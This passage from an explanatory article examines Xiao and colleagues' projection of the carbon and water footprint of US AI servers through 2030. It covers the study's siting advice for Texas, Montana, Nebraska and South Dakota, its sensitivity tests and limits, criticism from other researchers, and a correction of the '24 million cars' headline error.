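Efficiency measures reduce the water footprint much more than the carbon footprint. Cooling and other overheads use only 11% of the electricity, and the team found that reducing them could save about 7%. Keeping a larger share of the servers busy could save another 5.5%. But the best cooling practices cut on-site water use by over 85%, reducing the total water footprint by nearly 30%.

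Xiao and colleagues expect advanced liquid cooling to cut the water footprint by only 2.4% by 2030. Masanet is more hopeful about liquid cooling in general. New AI servers may tolerate coolant at 45 °C, which is warm enough in most climates to release its heat to the outside air without evaporating water. If many new data centers use this method, the Xiao study's figure for on-site water will turn out too high. The study implies an average US water usage effectiveness of 1.6 liters per kilowatt-hour in 2030, which is in the upper half of the range of published estimates, 0.22 to 2.5 liters.

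Together, the best practices cut carbon by 73% and water by 86% relative to the mid-case. Carbon, for example, falls from 187.5 Mt in the mid-case to 49.9 Mt in the best case. Cornell's press release gives the worst case as the baseline, but measured that way the cuts would be 88% and 97%.

Even the best case falls short of net zero, in which removal, restoration or offsets fully balance the remaining emissions or water use. Offsetting the 11 Mt of carbon left in 2030 would take 28 gigawatts of wind power or 43 of solar. AI companies had already claimed more than 13 gigawatts of renewables, so Xiao and colleagues think the gap could be manageable, but they call the best case itself "extremely challenging" to reach. With the worst practices, even the low-demand scenario leaves 71 Mt of carbon and 5,224 million cubic meters of water in 2030, and they see almost no chance of offsetting that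 much in time. They conclude that the industry is unlikely to reach net zero by 2030 without relying heavily on offsets whose real effect is uncertain.

### Limits of the projection

The study covers only the operation of the servers. It leaves out the emissions and water use from making the chips and constructing the buildings, which a full life-cycle assessment would include.

It also treats on-site emissions as negligible. That is reasonable for a data center that buys its power from the grid, but some companies now plan to generate their own. The Next Web's *How many cars’ worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?* mentions a planned Amazon campus in Texas that would burn its own fuel. A fleet with many such sites would emit more than an estimate based on ReEDS grid factors would show.

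The weakest input is probably the number of servers. Xiao and colleagues call official reports on the supply chain "largely opaque". They used public industry reports instead of commercial data. Commercial data might have been more accurate, but other researchers couldn't have checked it. They also left out market forces, geopolitics and future breakthroughs in algorithms. A more efficient model like China's DeepSeek could reduce the electricity each task needs, but it could also lead people to run so many more tasks that total electricity use rises.

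They tested six of their assumptions by varying them one at a time. The US share of servers had the largest effect. Lowering it from 53% to 30% reduces projected electricity use by 43%, and raising it to 70% increases electricity use by 32%. Varying the share of CoWoS capacity that goes to AI servers, or the servers' idle power, changes electricity use by roughly a quarter in either direction. Server lifetime, maximum power and the split between training and inference each change it by 10 to 16%. Carbon and water change by nearly the same percentages.

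Xiao and colleagues argue that their main conclusions hold unless the uncertainties are much larger than these ranges. That seems fair for the ranking of locations, which depends little on the number of servers. The totals are less certain because several assumptions could be wrong at once. If the US share were 30% and the AI share of CoWoS capacity were 40%, electricity use would be less than half the mid-case. The range of 24 to 44 Mt reflects only the five scenarios, so the real uncertainty is wider.

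## His advice on building AI data centers, and the responses

Fengqi You argues that AI can keep growing in the United States with far less environmental damage than it is now on course to cause. This would require companies to build new data centers where water and clean power are available, utilities to clean up the grid faster, and operators to improve their performance and disclose it. He made this case in interviews in November 2025, when his group's study of AI servers came out.

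His best argument is that companies can still choose where to build. "For the new projects, we have a chance to decide right now," he told Inside Climate News. According to the study, choosing better locations could by itself cut both the carbon emissions and the water footprint of AI servers by about half, without reducing computing. But that figure assumes that every server installed since 2024 goes to one of the best locations, so companies that switch to better sites later can't get the full reduction.

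In *3-year study maps CO2 spikes from AI data center boom*, Marshall (2025) quotes him as saying that AI's rapid growth need not bring "a penalty to our climate, to our water". This claim goes further than the study, in which even the best practices would leave about 11 Mt of emissions in 2030.

### The warning about Northern Virginia

Tax breaks, fiber-optic lines and nearby federal agencies made Northern Virginia the densest data center hub in the world. Fengqi You says the region doesn't have the energy and water to support AI's growth sustainably, and he wants policymakers to steer companies elsewhere now. In Wired's *If the US Has to Build Data Centers*, he compares the operators to neighbors who all go to the same grocery store at once, which makes the trip unpleasant "even if it may be the best shop in town".

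His argument is stronger on energy than on water. Virginia isn't among the ten most water-scarce states in the study, and Wired reports that it isn't short of water. Electricity is the greater worry there, because demand from data centers could keep the state from meeting its goal of 100% clean power by 2045.

Separate modeling at North Carolina State University suggests that spreading data centers more widely would spare Virginia the steepest rises in electricity prices, but that prices would still rise across the country, as would carbon emissions. Building outside Virginia therefore helps the climate only if the new sites have cleaner power.

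### The case for four other states

Fengqi You and his co-authors recommend building AI data centers in Texas, Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota. They ranked grid areas by carbon emissions and water use per kilowatt-hour, then compared states on water scarcity and renewable power potential. Texas, Nebraska and South Dakota are among the ten states with the most renewable potential and aren't among the ten with the worst water scarcity.

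Montana is a strange choice by these tests. Xiao and colleagues list it among the ten most water-scarce states and leave it out of the top ten for renewables, yet they credit all four states with low water scarcity. Fengqi You also told Inside Climate News that Montana has enough water. Xiao and colleagues probably chose it because of the low carbon and water figures for its electricity. State averages are a crude guide, and Masanet recommends assessing water stress at the level of the local water supply.

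Texas matters most to the plan, and it is also where the demand for power is hardest to meet. Its AI servers might need another 74 to 178 TWh of electricity a year, while the state now generates 139 TWh a year from renewables. If existing customers keep the power they have, Texas would have to expand its renewable output by 53% to 128% for AI alone. Meeting that demand with wind turbines running at an average of 35% of capacity would take roughly 24 to 58 gigawatts of new wind power. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this would require a lot of investment and that the state's transmission lines are already congested.

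Becher (2025), in *Are We Building AI Data Centers in the Wrong Places*, adds that the Texas grid may be too unstable for AI data centers because it is isolated and depends on the weather. Data center construction in Texas still quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, according to Wired.

The other three states have plenty of room but little infrastructure. In late 2025 Nebraska had 39 data centers and South Dakota five, out of more than 4,000 nationwide. Xiao and colleagues warn that existing internet connections there may suit only homes and ordinary industry, and that upgrades would add costs and emissions.

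Operators also seem to prefer sites near cities. NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* reports that 97.5% of 4,283 US data centers are in metropolitan or micropolitan areas. Those areas include small cities and the counties around them, so a data center outside Omaha or Sioux Falls would count. This makes the figure weaker evidence against the advice than it looks.

A bigger problem is that data centers in places with renewable potential may not run on renewable power. Nebraska has excellent wind, but its utilities invested heavily in natural gas in 2025, and a data center that runs on a new gas plant gets little benefit from the wind. Fuso Nerini, a co-author, told KTH that the decisive factor is how the energy is produced. The researchers' answer, quoted by adigaskell in *Quantifying The Environmental Impact Of AI Data Centers*, is to speed up clean energy "in the same places where AI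 computing is expanding". The siting advice therefore depends on decisions that mostly belong to utilities and governments.

To attract companies, Xiao and colleagues suggest tax exemptions and partnerships in which AI firms help pay for clean power and air pollution monitoring. They say these deals need transparent accounts so that the public doesn't bear the costs of private gains. Their worry is reasonable, since tax breaks helped to crowd Northern Virginia with data centers. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers should pay the full cost of the water infrastructure they need, which residents can otherwise end up paying.

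### Why low-carbon sites can use more water

A company that looked only at carbon might well choose a place with a lot of hydropower. A grid that gets half its electricity from hydropower and half from wind, for example, has almost no emissions, unlike one that gets half from gas and half from wind.

The ranking reverses when the grids are compared by water use. A modern gas plant with cooling towers evaporates roughly 0.8 liters per kilowatt-hour and wind turbines use none, so the first grid averages about 0.4 liters. Hydropower uses 4.32 or 84 liters, depending on how analysts count reservoir evaporation. The second grid therefore averages 2.2 or 42 liters, about five or a hundred times as much as the first.

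Masanet notes that the study doesn't specify which counting method it uses. This makes it hard to know how much better Oregon and Washington would rank under a more lenient one. An existing reservoir also loses about the same amount of water whoever buys the electricity. The penalty for hydropower therefore mostly divides up existing losses among buyers, but total losses would rise if demand from data centers led to new dams. In the study's scenario with cheap renewables, the Pacific states add wind and solar and expand hydropower more slowly.

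### Benchmarks, monitoring and offsets

Xiao and colleagues also want the industry to adopt benchmarks for energy, water and carbon that are specific to AI. They don't define these benchmarks, but power usage effectiveness (PUE) isn't enough, because it doesn't measure how much work the servers do. By the study's formula, a 10 kW server draws 3.6 kW when its chips are 20% busy and 6.2 kW when they are 60% busy. A data center with a PUE of 1.3 and chips that are 60% busy therefore uses about a third less electricity per unit of work than one with a PUE of 1.1 and chips that are 20% busy.

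They ask governments to work with industry on real-time monitoring, so that officials learn of problems before they do much damage. They also recommend that AI companies work closely with independent verifiers on offsets. Companies may soon rely on offsets more than ever, and long-term contracts and convincing credits are hard to secure on that scale. Even a verified offset may not replace water where it was used. A company that evaporates water in Arizona and restores a wetland in another river basin still leaves Arizona with less water.

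Disclosure is the least controversial of these ideas among researchers. Masanet asks for public data on water and efficiency at individual sites, and the Water Foundation wants operators to report their peak demand as well as their annual use. But in October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made data centers disclose their water use.

### Whether growth is inevitable

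Jean Su of the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, told Inside Climate News that "unfettered data center growth is not an inevitability" and that residents should have a say in whether new projects benefit them. Her group expects data centers to run mainly on gas. According to its *AI Data Center Boom Threatens U.S. Climate Goals*, data centers could take up 44% of the power-sector emissions that the US climate target for 2035 allows.

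Fengqi You could reply that better planning might let AI grow within resource limits, and that cleaner sites would help however many data centers companies build. But his study can't show that the growth is necessary or worthwhile, because all five scenarios assume that companies install the servers that factories can make, and none includes communities that refuse data centers.

Local campaigns stopped 20 data center projects worth $41 billion in the first quarter of 2026, the Water Foundation reports, and legislators had introduced moratorium bills in at least 11 states by early that year. The stopped projects are still small compared with the $700 billion the foundation expects technology companies to spend on US data centers in 2026. Su is right that any one project can be stopped, but there is little sign so far of a national halt.

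### Criticism of the estimates

In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, published in May 2026, Koomey and Masanet say that many recent assessments of AI's effects "lack rigor", though they don't name the study by Xiao and colleagues. One of their complaints is that forecasters often assume AI will transform the whole economy, when more moderate growth is also possible. That applies to the study at least in part, since the number of AI servers multiplies through 2030 even in its low-demand scenario.

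They also doubt that efficiency drives the growth in AI's electricity use. They think demand is rising because a new technology is spreading quickly. If so, the study's high-application scenario may be wrong to attribute extra demand to a rebound effect, even if its total turns out about right.

Masanet's October 2026 guide to estimating data center water use is more favorable to the study. He scored 31 studies from 1 to 3 on a list of good practices, mainly to show patterns across the field. The study by Xiao and colleagues got the top mark on 16 of the 21 criteria that applied to it. It was the only one with top marks for justifying all its main inputs and for matching its efficiency and power-plant figures to the right places, years and technologies.

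The paper got the lowest mark on four criteria, including the one on hydropower. Two others concern wording. The paper uses "footprint" for water about 60 times and "consumption" only twice, so a reader may not realize that "footprint" means water lost, not water withdrawn and later returned. The fourth low mark is for combining results, which seems a little harsh because the paper gives the overall split between water used on site and water used at power plants.

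Masanet also shows how far apart two estimates for 2030 can be. With the lowest published values, US data centers would use

295 TWh × (0.22 + 1.15) liters per kWh ≈ 400 million cubic meters

of water, where 0.22 is the water used on site and 1.15 the water used at power plants, both per kilowatt-hour that the computers use. With the highest values, the total is 612 × (2.5 + 13.3), or about 9,700 million, roughly 24 times as much. The figure of 0.22 comes from Xiao and colleagues, but it is their best case. Their mid-case is about 1.6, so anyone who cites 0.22 as their forecast has misread them.

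### Existing data centers and a changed outlook

In *Environmental burden of United States data centers in the artificial intelligence era* (2024), Guidi and colleagues estimated that 2,132 existing data centers caused more than 105 Mt of emissions from all kinds of computing in the year to August 2024. The mid-case of Xiao and colleagues is 26.8 Mt a year, but it covers only AI servers and is an average over 2024 to 2030.

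The electricity estimates are close, though, at about 190 TWh for Guidi and colleagues and 174 TWh in Xiao and colleagues' mid-case. Most of the gap in emissions comes from the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour. Guidi and colleagues put it at about 0.55 kg, well above the national average, because many data centers are in places that burn a lot of fossil fuel. Xiao and colleagues use 0.154 kg, which assumes a much cleaner grid.

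That assumption has been harder to defend since July 2025, when Congress cut back the clean-power subsidies included in the grid model. Wind and solar projects can still get the main tax credits if they began construction by July 4, 2026, or start operating by the end of 2027, so the cuts may have only a partial effect before 2030. The study's scenario with expensive renewables gives a rough estimate of the effect: emissions would be 20% higher, or about 32 Mt a year. If the grid stayed at its recent average of around 0.35 kg per kWh, the same 174 TWh would cause about 61 Mt a year, above the study's headline range of 24 to 44 Mt.

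Future demand is no clearer than it was. Masanet cites nine recent projections, compiled by the Electric Power Research Institute, that all US data centers will use anywhere from 235 to more than 1,000 TWh in 2030. The study's range for AI servers alone, 220 to 532 TWh, is compatible with most of that spread, so the projections don't confirm it or rule it out.

Two-thirds of new data center construction since 2022 has been in areas with high water stress, according to the Water Foundation. This supports Fengqi You's complaint about how companies choose sites and suggests that few of them are following his advice. He told Wired that the worst case would be for demand to grow faster than efficiency improves while the shift to renewables slows down. US policy has since made a slowdown in that shift more likely.

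### The "24 million cars" error

According to a widely shared headline, planned US data centers would emit as much carbon dioxide as 24 million cars. In August 2026 The Next Web explained that someone had apparently mistaken 24 million metric tons for 24 million cars. A typical American car emits about 4.6 metric tons a year, so the study's range of 24 to 44 million metric tons equals the emissions of roughly 5 to 10 million cars, which is the comparison the researchers make.

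In its correction, The Next Web mistakenly says that the headline number is for a "worst-case policy environment". The range is based on average cooling practices and a grid with federal support for clean power. With the worst practices, mid-case emissions would be about 60 Mt a year.

The usual comparison for water, the household use of 6 to 10 million Americans, understates what data centers consume. Masanet points out that much of the water a home takes in goes down the drain for treatment, while the water a data center consumes does not. Counting only water consumed, the study's figures would equal the household use of considerably more than 10 million people.
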